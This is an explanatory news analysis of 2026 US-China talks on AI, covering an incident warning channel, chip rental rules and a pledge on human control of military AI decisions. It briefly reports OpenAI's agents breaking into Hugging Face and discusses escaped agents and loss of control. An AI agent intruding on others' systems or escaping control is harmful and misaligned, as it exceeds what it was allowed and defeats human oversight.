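Anthropic's Mythos model helped restart talks between the US and China. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in Washington and Beijing about the model's hacking abilities had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. But Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, said almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

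The two governments first discussed AI in their regular trade talks in September, at a round in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted by Yicai. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the discussion, United Daily News reports. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, their governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

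Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. McGuire thought its limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

In mid-November, much of the incident channel's design was still undecided, or at least not public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents to tell each other about. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

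Such a channel is much easier to agree on than a speed limit. A warning about an escaped agent is useful to both countries whoever is ahead, and sending one doesn't require either to slow down. The channel could also help with a later agreement if officials got used to sharing technical information and learned how seriously the other side takes losing control. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

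On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article also quoted a Chinese scholar who said America needed to take concrete steps to deal with the problems its new rules had caused.

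Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He said competition would not affect this promise, but American laboratories still had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither the promise nor the incident channel limits how fast either country can improve its AI. Pressure over chips has therefore not stopped the talks, but it has not yet produced the kind of agreement that pacing would need.

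United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
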